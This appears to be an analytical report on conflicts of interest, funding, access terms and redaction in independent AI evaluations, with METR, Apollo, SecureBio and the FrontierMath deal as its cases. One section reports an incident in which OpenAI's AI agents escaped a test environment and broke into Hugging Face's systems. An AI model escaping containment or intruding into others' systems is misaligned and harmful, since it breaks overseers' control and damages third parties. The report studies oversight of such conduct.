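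Epoch then published the terms. OpenAI owns all 300 problems and has the solutions to 250 of them. It would receive the other 50 problems without solutions. Epoch can test any company's model on the whole set and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. Unlike its competitors, OpenAI could therefore study most of the test in advance.

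The 50 problems are a holdout set, which the evaluator withholds to check whether a model's score on the rest of the test is genuine. If a model solved 60% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 20% of equally hard holdout problems, readers would have good reason to doubt the 60%. But a holdout of 50 can reveal only large differences. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both sets, the two scores could easily differ by 5 or 10 percentage points by chance. The gap would have to be at least about 13 points to be convincing evidence of a problem.

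Besiroglu said in the apology that OpenAI had not seen the holdout set and that the set let Epoch verify results independently. Epoch AI later wrote that it was still finalising the set and that OpenAI would see the problem statements, so even the apology somewhat overstated the safeguard.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. When Meyer asked, OpenAI hadn't yet replied. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", which went further than the evidence available then. But he also reasonably asked OpenAI to explain its business arrangements with Epoch and how it had used its access. A developer that promises not to train on a test can still run many versions of a model on it and keep whichever scores best. The final score will then tend to overstate how well the model handles new problems.

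### What Epoch could have disclosed

Besiroglu said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing more, but Epoch later clarified that the agreement didn't prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch admitted that many contributors hadn't known about the sponsorship and that it should have communicated with them more systematically.

The contributors arguably needed the information more than anyone, because they can't take back problems that OpenAI already owns. Readers who learn about the funding late can still give the score less weight. Some mathematicians might have been willing to write problems for a test that checked developers' claims, but not for a developer to use in its own research. They couldn't make that choice without knowing who would see their work.

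Epoch had fewer options with the public, but it could have refused to sign a contract that gave the sponsor control over disclosure, or delayed the announcement by a few weeks until OpenAI agreed to disclosure. It could perhaps have published on time and said that a sponsor it wasn't free to name had paid for the problems. That would have annoyed readers, but it would have warned them, and journalists would presumably have asked which company it was.

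A funding statement should include what the funder received in return. OpenAI had access to the answers to the benchmark's mathematics problems because it had commissioned them. Someone had to pay the mathematicians, and a sponsor can't easily make a problem easier for its own model by paying for it. OpenAI's real advantage was access to the answers, so a disclosure that said only "OpenAI funded this benchmark" would have been true but would have left out the most important fact.

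Epoch promised to do better, and had good reason to, because OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of harder problems. It said that all future contributors would have access to information about industry funding and data access before they took part, and that it would proactively publish sponsorship and data-access agreements. Readers of any later Epoch benchmark should be able to find out, from the first version, who paid, who owns the questions and who can see the answers.

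### METR takes donations and free tokens

FrontierMath was a commissioned benchmark. Developers can also pay for evaluations of their own models, which is a more direct conflict of interest. Evaluators disagree about whether to accept this money.

METR relies on donations and says independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

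METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Developers usually charge by the token, so free tokens are free use of a paid product. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering.

Free tokens for testing a model are barely a gift, like a car lent to a reviewer for a test drive. Free tokens for METR's own engineering are more like letting the reviewer keep the car for the daily commute. If a developer withdrew engineering tokens worth, say, $2 million a year at list prices, METR would have to raise that much or write its software more slowly.

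The size of the problem depends on how many developers give METR tokens. If three companies each give a similar amount, METR can lose one and do its engineering with the others' models, but a company that gives nearly all the tokens has leverage. METR deserves credit for disclosing the tokens, because many people wouldn't think of them as income. Readers would learn much more from a figure for each company, even a rough one, than from the word "significant".

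Donations can create conflicts too. A donor to METR might own shares in a developer, or have given so much that METR would struggle without them. METR's list of supporters gives no amounts and ends with "many others". Government money has a similar effect, since the UK institute and the European AI Office both have policies that a finding might support or undermine. These conflicts are probably weaker than those created by direct payment from a developer, because most METR donors presumably want accurate warnings and have no model to sell.

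METR also restricts who can see some information of this kind. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, and lists lab relationships and funding among the information they cover. METR's main concern is leaks, but the restrictions also mean that an analyst who doesn't know about a donation can't be swayed by it. However, readers can't tell an evaluator that has no sensitive funding from one that keeps it confidential, so it would help here too if evaluators with none said so explicitly.

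### Apollo Research asks for the market rate

Apollo Research, whose work includes testing models for deceptive behaviour, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it says that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. Its reason is that AI evaluation should be modelled on larger, well-established industries, where people get paid for their work.

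This argument has some merit, because an evaluator that depends on donations can only grow as fast as donors allow, and donors can lose interest. If every developer had to have each new model tested, philanthropy might not cover the cost, and it would be odd for charities to pay the safety costs of some of the richest companies in the world. Charging for evaluations also makes the relationship easier to describe, because an evaluator can report what it was paid more easily than the value of a favour.

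To limit conflicts of interest, Apollo refuses payment that depends on what an evaluation finds. It also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without the rule on grants, a developer could get around the first rule by paying a flat fee for an evaluation and then rewarding a lenient report with a generous grant for "general research".

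Neither rule deals with repeat business. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $300,000 per evaluation, whatever the result. The evaluator guesses that it has a 90% chance of being hired again after a mild report and a 60% chance after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs it 30% of $300,000, or $90,000, in expected income from the next contract alone, even though nobody has broken a rule or made a threat.

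How much the $90,000 matters depends on the rest of the evaluator's income. An organisation with twenty clients can afford to lose one, but an organisation that gets most of its money from one developer may have to lay people off if that developer leaves. The developer's share of a paid evaluator's total income is therefore more informative than the fee.

Apollo Research's published norms don't include a promise to disclose payment in each report, although Apollo says they are only some details of its policy. Only readers who know about the norms can infer from them that the developer probably paid for an evaluation, and even they can't be sure, because the word "generally" in the norms allows exceptions.

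### SecureBio charges some developers for costs

SecureBio asks for-profit firms to cover the cost of some assessments and accepts no money for others. It never agrees to funding that depends on the results, and it doesn't let AI developers control its work organisationally or financially. It says that every public report will disclose whether it received funding. This is one of the ways it applies AEF-1, which it helped write.

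Disclosing funding in each report is clearly better than relying on a general policy page. Someone who downloads a PDF about biological risk may never visit SecureBio's website, and they couldn't learn from a policy that allows both paid and unpaid work which kind they are reading. Disclosure in each report also requires SecureBio to say when work was unpaid, so readers can recognize a missing funding statement as a mistake.

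Charging a developer only for costs may create nearly as much of a conflict of interest as charging a market rate, because most of an evaluator's costs are salaries. If SecureBio counts staff time as a cost, a developer that pays for an assessment is paying the people who carry it out, and they have some reason to want the developer to come back. SecureBio gives up the profit, so it has less to gain from extra contracts than a company with shareholders would. Readers would benefit from knowing which costs the developer covered, since $50,000 for computing and laboratory consultants is different from $50,000 towards the lead author's salary.

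All three organisations also depend on developers for access that money can't replace, since none of them can test an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. An evaluator that loses access to the leading models loses much of its purpose, so it has an incentive to protect that access. METR has acknowledged this incentive, as NPR reported. The incentive can be just as strong for an evaluator that takes no money from developers as for one that they pay, and may be stronger because the unpaid evaluator has no contract to enforce.

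### Pooled funding

Apollo Research presents its payment policy as temporary, until the field reaches a state where "other mechanisms may be promising". One candidate is a pooled fund that developers would pay into, perhaps in proportion to their revenue or the number of models they release. An independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them from the fund.

The main advantage of pooling is that the developer of the tested model no longer chooses the evaluator or decides whether to hire it again. In the example above, the evaluator would lose nothing from a harsh report unless the fund's managers disliked it. Pooling also makes the evaluator less dependent on any one developer. If five developers contribute equally, each provides 20% of the money, and an evaluator that upsets one can still expect the other four to pay.

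Pooling doesn't remove interests that the developers share. All five might prefer evaluators who define "dangerous" narrowly, work quickly and don't ask for much access. If the developers appoint the fund's managers, or can stop contributing whenever they like, the evaluators will still have reason to please the industry as a whole. A compulsory government levy would be harder for developers to influence, though evaluators would then depend on the government.

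A pooled fund can pay an evaluator to test a model, but it can't make the developer provide access. Developers could nominally accept the fund's choice of evaluator but give those they dislike only three days with an early version of the model. For pooling to work, contributors would need to accept the assigned evaluator on fixed access terms.

METR receives some of its money from pooled philanthropic funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden. These funds can protect an evaluator from the wishes of any single donor, but they also make it harder for readers to see where the money came from. If one donor supplies half of a fund's money and owns a large stake in an AI company, readers can't learn that from the fund's name. The evaluator could ask the fund whether any contributor above a certain share has such a stake, and publish the answer without naming the contributor.

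### Shares and recusal

An evaluator with no financial conflicts of its own can still employ people with a stake in the result. For example, AI developers often pay staff partly in shares, and an employee who leaves for an evaluator may keep those shares for years because shares in a private company can be hard to sell. That person may then evaluate a company whose success would benefit them financially.

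Apollo Research excludes anyone it considers to have a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating that organisation. This rule has the advantage of being automatic. METR more flexibly weighs skills against bias, which lets it keep a valuable expert on a project where the bias looks small. But the people making that judgement need the expert's help and have a deadline, so they may be tempted to underestimate the bias. An automatic rule seems better for shares, because ownership is a matter of fact and an evaluator can usually find someone else to do the work.

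Apollo's rule, as published, leaves some cases open. It covers an interest in the organisation under evaluation but not in its competitors, even though someone with shares in Anthropic has a financial reason to find fault with OpenAI's models. It also doesn't mention a spouse's shares or specify how large or direct an interest must be to count. Almost anyone with a pension has a small interest in Alphabet, the parent company of Google DeepMind, and recusing them all would leave almost nobody to test Google's models.

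A reasonable solution would be to bar the lead evaluator from directly holding shares or options in any frontier developer, including competitors of the one under evaluation. Other staff could hold them if they stayed out of evaluations where the holdings created a conflict of interest. Nobody would need to disclose ordinary index funds. The drawback is that some former developer staff couldn't lead evaluations until they were able to sell their shares, but they could still advise on methods or evaluate models from companies where their shares created no conflict.

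Recusal has to cover the whole evaluation, not just the final signature. A person with shares could influence an evaluation by choosing the tests, deciding which runs count as cheating, softening a sentence in the draft, or talking informally with colleagues. Small organisations will find full recusal difficult, especially when the person with the shares is the head of the organisation. Even if the head stays out of every meeting on the project, the person who signs the report still depends on the head for promotion and pay. In that case, it is better for the head to sell the shares, or at least for the board to approve the report.

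METR commits to mitigating conflicts of interest where possible and disclosing any unmitigated ones in its reports on companies. This wording doesn't require METR to mention a conflict it thinks it has dealt with, so readers may never hear about a recusal. SecureBio makes a broader promise to disclose other potential conflicts relevant to the assessment. That is better for readers, who might disagree that a conflict has been resolved. METR could easily add a sentence such as "one employee with shares in the developer took no part in this evaluation."

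### Jobs, donations and relationships

Past employment is harder to judge than shares. Someone who spent three years on a developer's safety team knows how its models work and where the weak spots are likely to be, so evaluators have good reason to hire them. But that person may also have friends there and believe the company's account of itself, or may have left after an argument and want to prove a point. An evaluator can disclose the tie without settling which of these applies. The disclosure should give the person's former team, the dates they worked there and their role in the evaluation, since someone from the team that built the safeguards being tested has a closer tie than someone who worked in sales five years ago.

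Future employment may have more influence, because testers can still affect it. A tester who hopes to join OpenAI next year has some reason to be agreeable. The prospect of a job could also encourage tougher testing, since a developer might want to hire whoever found the most serious flaw in its model. Evaluators should require staff to report job talks with a developer as soon as they begin, and should take the person off that developer's evaluations until the talks end. People will be reluctant to tell their employer they are thinking of leaving, so the rule works best if they can tell a designated person outside their line of management.

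A developer's employees can donate to an evaluator even when the developer itself can't fund it. Employees whose shares have become valuable may have a lot to give, and many care about AI safety. METR can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The phrase "at the direction of" covers an employee who asks a foundation or a donation account to send the money. As worded on METR's page, the rule applies to employees, but former employees who still hold shares and outside investors have a similar financial interest. Evaluators should say whether they accept money from them.

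This rule also blocks well-meant donations. A safety researcher at a developer may want to support METR because they don't trust their employer to test itself, and METR has to refuse the money. It's probably right to refuse. Outsiders couldn't distinguish that researcher from a colleague who wanted METR to be grateful, and METR would spend more time explaining the donations than they were worth.

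Close personal relationships are the most awkward ties to disclose. A reader has good reason to care if the person who scored the dangerous runs lives with the person who built the safeguards. But publishing the details could embarrass people who have done nothing wrong, including the partner at the developer, who never agreed to appear in an evaluation report. METR has acknowledged some of these relationships in general terms.

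Describing ties by role is a workable compromise. The evaluator can write that "one of three people who scored the transcripts has a close personal relationship with a member of the developer's safety staff", without naming anyone or saying whether they are married, siblings or old friends. In a very small team, colleagues and the developer will guess who it is, but they probably know already, and the disclosure is for readers who don't. How much a tie matters also depends on what the person did, so one between an evaluator's office manager and a developer's lawyer barely needs mentioning.

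People in a small field go to the same conferences, write papers together and attend each other's parties. If every report listed all these ties, readers would skip the list and miss the ones that mattered. A sensible rule would require evaluators to disclose shared households, family, close friendships, recent co-authorship and direct supervision within the past few years, but not acquaintances.

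### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Recusal works for ties that exist when the evaluation begins, but ties can also develop during the work, and rotation is meant for those. After several evaluations of the same developer, a lead evaluator may become friendly with its staff and find it harder to report their serious mistakes. The evaluator may also want to defend their own record, because reporting a long-standing flaw in this year's model could mean admitting that last year's evaluation missed it. Under a rotation rule, someone else would take over as lead after, say, three evaluations or two years.

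Elicitation improves with practice on a particular developer's models, so the evaluator would lose some skill with each rotation. A newcomer may get worse performance out of the same model and wrongly conclude that it is safe. If rotation meant changing organisations, results would also be harder to compare over time. METR's time-horizon series, for example, is useful largely because one organisation has kept measuring the same thing. Rotating the lead within an organisation and keeping the former lead available to answer technical questions would be less disruptive.

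A cooling-off period is a gap between working for a developer and evaluating it, or between evaluating it and going to work there. A one-year gap after leaving a developer would be fairly easy to apply, since new recruits could test other companies' models in the meantime. A gap before joining a developer is harder to apply, because staff would have to rule out some of the best-paid jobs in their profession for a year, and some good candidates would decline to work for the evaluator.

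The most serious objection to both measures is that the field is small. There may be only two or three organisations that can test a model for a particular biological risk, so requiring a developer to change evaluators every few years could leave it with nobody suitable. A strict cooling-off rule could leave a team without its only good virologist if that person used to work at OpenAI. An unbiased evaluator who can't get a model to show what it can do is not much use to readers, and may falsely reassure them.

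The objection is weaker for senior people than for specialists, though. An evaluator may need a particular virologist to judge a protocol, but it rarely needs a particular person to sign the report. It could require rotation and cooling-off periods for the two or three people with the final say, and disclose the ties of the specialists it can't replace. As the field grows, it could extend the rules to more staff.

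If an evaluator can't stop staff from moving to developers, it can still tell readers when they do. A report can't disclose a job that its author accepts six months later, but the evaluator could add a dated note to the online version if anyone who led the work joins the developer within a year. SecureBio already commits to publishing corrections to its reports when it discovers errors or changes its opinion, so adding these notes wouldn't require much new process. A note wouldn't prove that the job influenced the report, and in most cases the job probably had no influence. But readers would want to know if three successive lead evaluators joined the same developer.

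### What a usable statement contains

A statement about funding and ties can be short and still give readers what they need. For a fictional developer called Northgate, it might read:

> Northgate paid us a flat fee of $240,000 for this evaluation, regardless of our findings. The fee was 12% of our income in the year to 30 June 2026. Northgate received our report and summary scores, but not our test questions or answers. In the same year it gave us free model use worth about $400,000 at list prices. We used a quarter of that for this evaluation and the rest for our own research. We are discussing a further contract with Northgate. One of our engineers holds shares in Northgate and took no part in this work. One of the three people who scored transcripts has a close personal relationship with a member of Northgate's safety staff. A colleague with no ties to Northgate rescored 60 of the transcripts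 that person had scored and disagreed on two. Nobody who worked on the evaluation has discussed a job with Northgate in the past year. We asked all contributors about shares, past employment, job discussions and close relationships on 3 July 2026.

The statement identifies the payer and what it received in return, which FrontierMath's acknowledgement omitted. It gives both the fee and the fee's share of the evaluator's income, because $240,000 could be negligible to a large consultancy but enough to keep a small non-profit running for a year. If the fee is confidential, the evaluator can give the share alone, or a range such as 10–20%. An evaluator that took no fee should say so and still report the free model use.

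The period a disclosure covers matters because ties and payments change. An evaluator could truthfully write "We receive no funding from Northgate" a month after a large grant from Northgate ended. Twelve months seems a reasonable minimum for income, and disclosures of past employment should probably go back a few years. The evaluator should also disclose payments it expects, since an expected contract can influence a report more than a completed one.

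For each personal tie, the statement gives the person's role and what the evaluator did about the tie. A general assurance such as "We take conflicts of interest seriously" would give readers nothing to assess. With the rescoring result, they can judge whether the relationship affected the scores. Two disagreements in 60 suggest it had little effect, while twenty would have been alarming. One sentence is enough for the engineer with shares because she took no part in the evaluation.

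Stating when the evaluator asked its contributors about conflicts of interest shows that it did ask. A careless evaluator that never asked its staff about shares could still truthfully write that it "is not aware of any conflicts".

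## Access, developer review and redaction

A developer can largely shape an evaluator's findings even if the evaluator takes none of its money and employs nobody who holds its shares. The developer decides which version of the model to hand over, for how long, and with which safeguards switched on. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that evaluators also sign contracts with the companies they test. Such a contract can give the developer a say in what the evaluator publishes. Readers need to know these terms for the same reason they need to know about fees and shares.

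### How access shapes a finding

If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of its attempts, an evaluator with time for 20 attempts has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no success. With 200 attempts, that chance falls below 2%. An evaluator who had time for only 20 could honestly report that the model never completed the task. The developer would get a reassuring result without paying for it, and perhaps without intending to, if the launch date left only three days for testing.

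The version of the model tested matters too. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score close to zero on a biology test even if it knows the answers. If someone later finds a way around the refusals, the low score will have given false reassurance. An evaluator that tests only a version without safeguards may overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the product. An early version may also lack skills that the model acquires in the last weeks of training.

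Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An unreleased model is valuable to thieves, each outside login is another credential they could steal, and a company can't delay a release indefinitely for more testing. So a limit on access isn't evidence of bad faith. But readers can't allow for a limit they don't know about, and they usually depend on the evaluator to disclose it.

### AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard

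Evaluators have written some rules on access themselves. AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, hosted the Forum's public launch in San Diego. Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*, advertised the release of a new standard for independent evaluations, presumably AEF-1, and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, among others. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also Transluce's head of governance, according to NPR. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it.

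Evaluators wrote the standard that readers are supposed to hold them to. They probably know better than anyone what goes wrong in negotiations with developers, but they may also prefer rules they already meet. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a hostile critic, counts twelve member organisations and argues that many have close ties to the AI industry through their staff and donors.

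In its published principles, SecureBio gives examples of how it meets each of five conditions in AEF-1, though another member could meet them differently.

The access condition covers both the model and the resources to test it. SecureBio tests pre-release versions that are as close as possible to what customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. Because a developer can refuse, SecureBio discloses which versions it had for each test, and states in the public report if its access was too limited to assess anything relevant.

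Under the condition on conflicts of interest, SecureBio discloses its funding and other relevant ties.

SecureBio chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. The developer sees each report before publication and can point out confidential business information for redaction. OpenAI had much more power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, because it could have blocked a conclusion about risk.

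The condition on methods and results covers most of what a technical reader would look for. SecureBio reports the tests it ran, the software and tools it put around the model, the results, and the period in which it could use the model (its access window). If the window or the model version was inadequate, it describes the likely effect on its judgement of the risk. This is more useful than a remark that time was limited. In the example above, the evaluator could write that it made only 20 attempts and would probably have missed a task that the model completes 2% of the time.

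Under the last condition, SecureBio may withhold dangerous detail and protected intellectual property, but a developer has no authority to redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When SecureBio redacts information, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio itself decides whether its access was sufficient, which ties are relevant and whether a redaction is material. It's hard to see who else could, since outsiders mostly lack the information. But an evaluator that hopes to be invited back will be tempted to say that three days of access was enough.

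In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) includes this temptation among his complaints about AEF-1, along with what he sees as gaps in its rules on jobs, family and donors. He argues that the standard can't deal with developers using future access to influence current work. He seems to be right, though no standard that binds only evaluators could do much about this, because a developer doesn't have to explain why it didn't invite an evaluator back. An evaluator can at least disclose how many days it had, how many attempts it ran, and which requests the developer refused, so that readers can judge for themselves.

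SecureBio has added practices of its own to the standard. Where publication is appropriate, it issues its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. It also limits what the developer learns from the testing:

- It keeps holdout sets and regularly tests models on them.
- It doesn't give developers the answers to its other private tasks. OpenAI, by contrast, had the solutions to most of FrontierMath.
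- It reports summary scores only, so a developer can't tell which tasks its model failed and train for them.
- It puts canary strings in its tests. These are distinctive pieces of text that help to show whether a test has leaked.

These practices protect future evaluations more than the current one, but they also affect how much readers should trust a score. SecureBio also keeps a dated log of changes to its principles, so readers of an old report can find out which version applied at the time.

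### Three agreements between METR and OpenAI

Readers can't learn from a policy page what a developer agreed to in a particular case. Between May and August 2026, METR published three pieces of work that involved OpenAI, and the terms differed each time. METR labels all three "Partnership" in the index of its risk assessments.

METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed OpenAI's approval. For its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and answered METR's detailed questionnaire about what their models could do and how the companies used and monitored them internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, reports that the companies let METR publish without their approval. METR also drew on a pilot in which one of its staff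 spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the company's system for monitoring AI agents.

METR thus had editorial control over the Frontier Risk Report, so readers can be fairly confident that the conclusions are METR's own. METR acknowledged that the public version lacks some supporting context, but it didn't mark every omission, so readers may not be able to tell which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see.

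The third piece of work was an investigation of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, work onsite to find out what the agents had done and why. Their report came out on 26 August, and METR included the word "brief" in the title.

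The investigators had planned two days onsite but spent six. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that the investigators could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of the report. OpenAI could presumably have refused, and the public would have received a less thorough report. An evaluator that asks for more time should disclose whether the developer agreed.

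Three other limits affected the evidence:

- The investigators could not query the model involved. They could read what the agents had written but couldn't put new questions to the model or test an explanation by running it again.
- They had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the datasets they were analysing, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts than the one they first received. Even so, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.
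- There was far too much material for people to read. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. At five seconds an entry, one person working eight hours a day would need about 208 days for the message board alone. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000 in model use.

Access includes resources as well as permission. A small non-profit that had to pay $400,000 for model use might have read only a sample and missed something.

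OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published findings, except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. This gave it very broad power over the findings, but the exception was valuable because readers could still see the terms. The investigators also described the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions.

METR therefore had more freedom in May, but readers of the August report could learn more about what was missing and how much it mattered. An ideal report would offer both, and nothing in either arrangement suggests that this is impossible. OpenAI accepted different terms for each piece of work, so readers can't infer the terms of one from another, and the evaluator has to disclose them every time.

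### Redaction and suppression

Some redactions protect the public. If a model gives a tester correct instructions for making a virus more transmissible, the evaluator shouldn't publish them. Other redactions protect a developer's legitimate secrets, such as how it trains its models, or a third party's information. Removing a finding because it makes the developer look bad, however, is suppression.

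Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed similar limits on developers' redactions when evaluators work inside AI companies. As Charnock and colleagues summarise his proposal, the developer could redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

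"Commercially sensitive" is the loosest of these categories. Almost any bad result could reduce a company's sales, so its lawyers could use this category to justify suppressing one. The word "simply" also makes the rule depend on the developer's motive, which readers can't see and evaluators can only guess at.

A more practical test is whether the developer would want the same information removed if the result had been good. Suppose a developer's filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and the developer agrees to let the evaluator publish that figure. If the next version blocks only 60%, the developer can't credibly claim that the new figure is a trade secret.

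Security redactions are harder to judge, because a serious flaw is unfavourable to the developer and may also be dangerous to publish. The evaluator can usually report the flaw without explaining how to exploit it, for example by saying that a simple change switches off the developer's monitoring but not which change. The danger also tends to shrink once the developer has fixed the flaw, so a security redaction may not need to last long. During the pilot at Anthropic, the company fixed one problem less than 24 hours after METR identified it. An evaluator could agree a date with the developer for restoring the text, or at least for reconsidering the redaction.

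When material may be dangerous, SecureBio checks it against the BioTIER refusal set (apparently a collection of biological content that models should refuse to provide) or consults academics, civil society groups and governments. Its principles mention no outside check on intellectual property claims, although a developer has more to gain from exaggerating those than from exaggerating danger. A lawyer with no ties to the developer could review disputed passages at modest cost.

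A report should state whether redactions affect its conclusions, because even legitimate ones can change what a reader should believe. A black bar or an ellipsis shows only that text was removed. Readers can't examine that text, but someone who has read it can tell them whether it would have changed their minds.

A bare statement that "no redaction is material" is less helpful than it could be, because a redaction can remove a conclusion, a qualification to a conclusion, or the evidence for one. An evaluator could write, "We removed two passages at the developer's request. Neither changes our conclusions, but the second contained most of our evidence that the monitoring works." Readers would then know that the claim about monitoring rests mostly on the evaluator's word, and that they can check the other claims against the evidence in the report.

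The rule has two weaknesses. The evaluator judges its own redactions, and may be reluctant to admit that it agreed to remove something important. The developer might also try to redact the statement itself. The agreement for the investigation at OpenAI suggests a remedy for the second problem: agreeing in advance on passages that the developer can't change. These passages should include the description of the terms, the number of redactions and the statement of their effect.

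### Embedded assessments

Embedded assessments, which usually take place in the developer's offices, make it much easier for an evaluator to notice what the developer's account leaves out, because the evaluator can question engineers and read incident logs. But the evaluator also sees far more that the developer will want to keep confidential, so the terms of publication matter more than they do for an ordinary test.

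Amodei said in September 2026 that Anthropic would host an outside team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that some developers have since published principles for third-party assessments, and it links to OpenAI's principles.

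Principles and an essay by a chief executive can help hold a company to its word, but its contract with the evaluator determines what happens when the evaluator wants to publish something embarrassing. Developers could publish the contract's clauses on access, review and redaction in full, including any promise not to suppress findings, because those clauses contain no model weights or training methods.

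Apollo Research welcomes the commitments but warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes organising the evaluations around verifying or falsifying the developer's safety claims. This would also make suppression easier to spot, because if a developer has made eight public claims and the report assesses only seven, readers can see that one is missing.

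The AI Evaluator Forum has also set conditions for embedded evaluators in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Under these conditions, evaluators keep full editorial control and are transparent about their methods, findings, access and the broader terms of the evaluation. Developers should embed several evaluation organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. A developer would find it harder to suppress a finding that two separate teams had made.

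The letter also asks for evaluators that have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture, which promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, would probably struggle to meet that condition.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended. They also recommend that the developer grant requests for further information by default and give the evaluator a specific reason for any refusal. It would help readers if the evaluator published these refusals, with the reasons where possible. Even one line would be informative, such as "We asked to interview the monitoring team and the developer declined."

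Some of the security measures that reassure developers about embedded assessments also give developers control over the evidence. Evaluators may have to use company laptops, accept an escort and let the developer screen their notes before they leave the building. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control over access, notes and records could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility. An evaluator should therefore disclose whether it could take its own notes away, because someone writing up weeks of work from screened notes may leave something out without realising it.

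The timing of an assessment can bias the published record even if nobody interferes with the work. If each assessment needs a fresh invitation, a developer may invite evaluators only when it expects favorable results. A fixed schedule avoids this problem but gives the developer time to make itself look better before each visit. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with periodic reviews in the interim. Under either arrangement, they also favor targeted investigations after serious incidents. Until a continuous presence is in place, evaluators reporting on a one-off review should disclose who proposed it and whether the parties have agreed to another.

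Their paper sets out four levels of public disclosure:

| What the public gets | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They don't know that an assessment took place |
| A statement giving the developer, purpose and dates | They can ask what the evaluators found, but may take the visit itself as reassurance |
| A summary of scope, access, findings and limits | They can see the conclusions, but not enough evidence to check them |
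| A detailed report with methods, evidence and reasoning | They can tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones |

An exit clause can undo the two fuller kinds of report by letting the developer block publication of the findings, although the developer must still allow disclosure of the purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues note that this could encourage more developers to take part. But it could also badly mislead readers. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, four of them unfavourable, and developers block three of those four. Readers then see findings from seven assessments, only one of them unfavourable, so the proportion of bad results appears to be about 14% instead of 40%.

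The requirement to disclose purpose and dates makes an exit clause less harmful, because readers can at least count the assessments that produced no report. Without the requirement, they might not know those assessments had taken place. In the example, three out of ten assessments produced no report, which should worry readers. A developer might have an innocent reason for blocking publication, but it would then have some incentive to explain that reason.

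Charnock and colleagues call for guarantees that developers can't block publication, and they don't include an exit clause among their recommendations. They want detailed reports at least every three months. Before each one, the developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with reasons for declining any recommendation. Being able to dispute a finding publicly may make the developer less inclined to argue for removing it beforehand.

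Developers may restrict access for fear that an evaluator's notes will end up in a lawsuit, and evaluators should take that risk seriously. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract should require evaluators to warn the developer of any legal demand, where the law allows it, and to seek confidential treatment for sensitive material. They also suggest a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Readers would want to know whether the developer made that promise, because an evaluator that could be sued over its report has a reason to soften it.

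### Government guidance

Government institutes have written about what evaluators should report, but they have concentrated on method. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the views of an AI measurement network that AISI coordinates, whose members are institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Its eight areas of consensus include clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. None concerns the evaluator's relationship with the developer, and what to share and what to withhold remains an open question.

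ISED, Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, has since addressed this question in a post for the same network, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post asks evaluators to report at least the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limits on interpretation, and any potential conflicts of interest. It also says almost every evaluation should give a confidence interval. A score of 83 out of 100 is compatible with a range from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may not be better.

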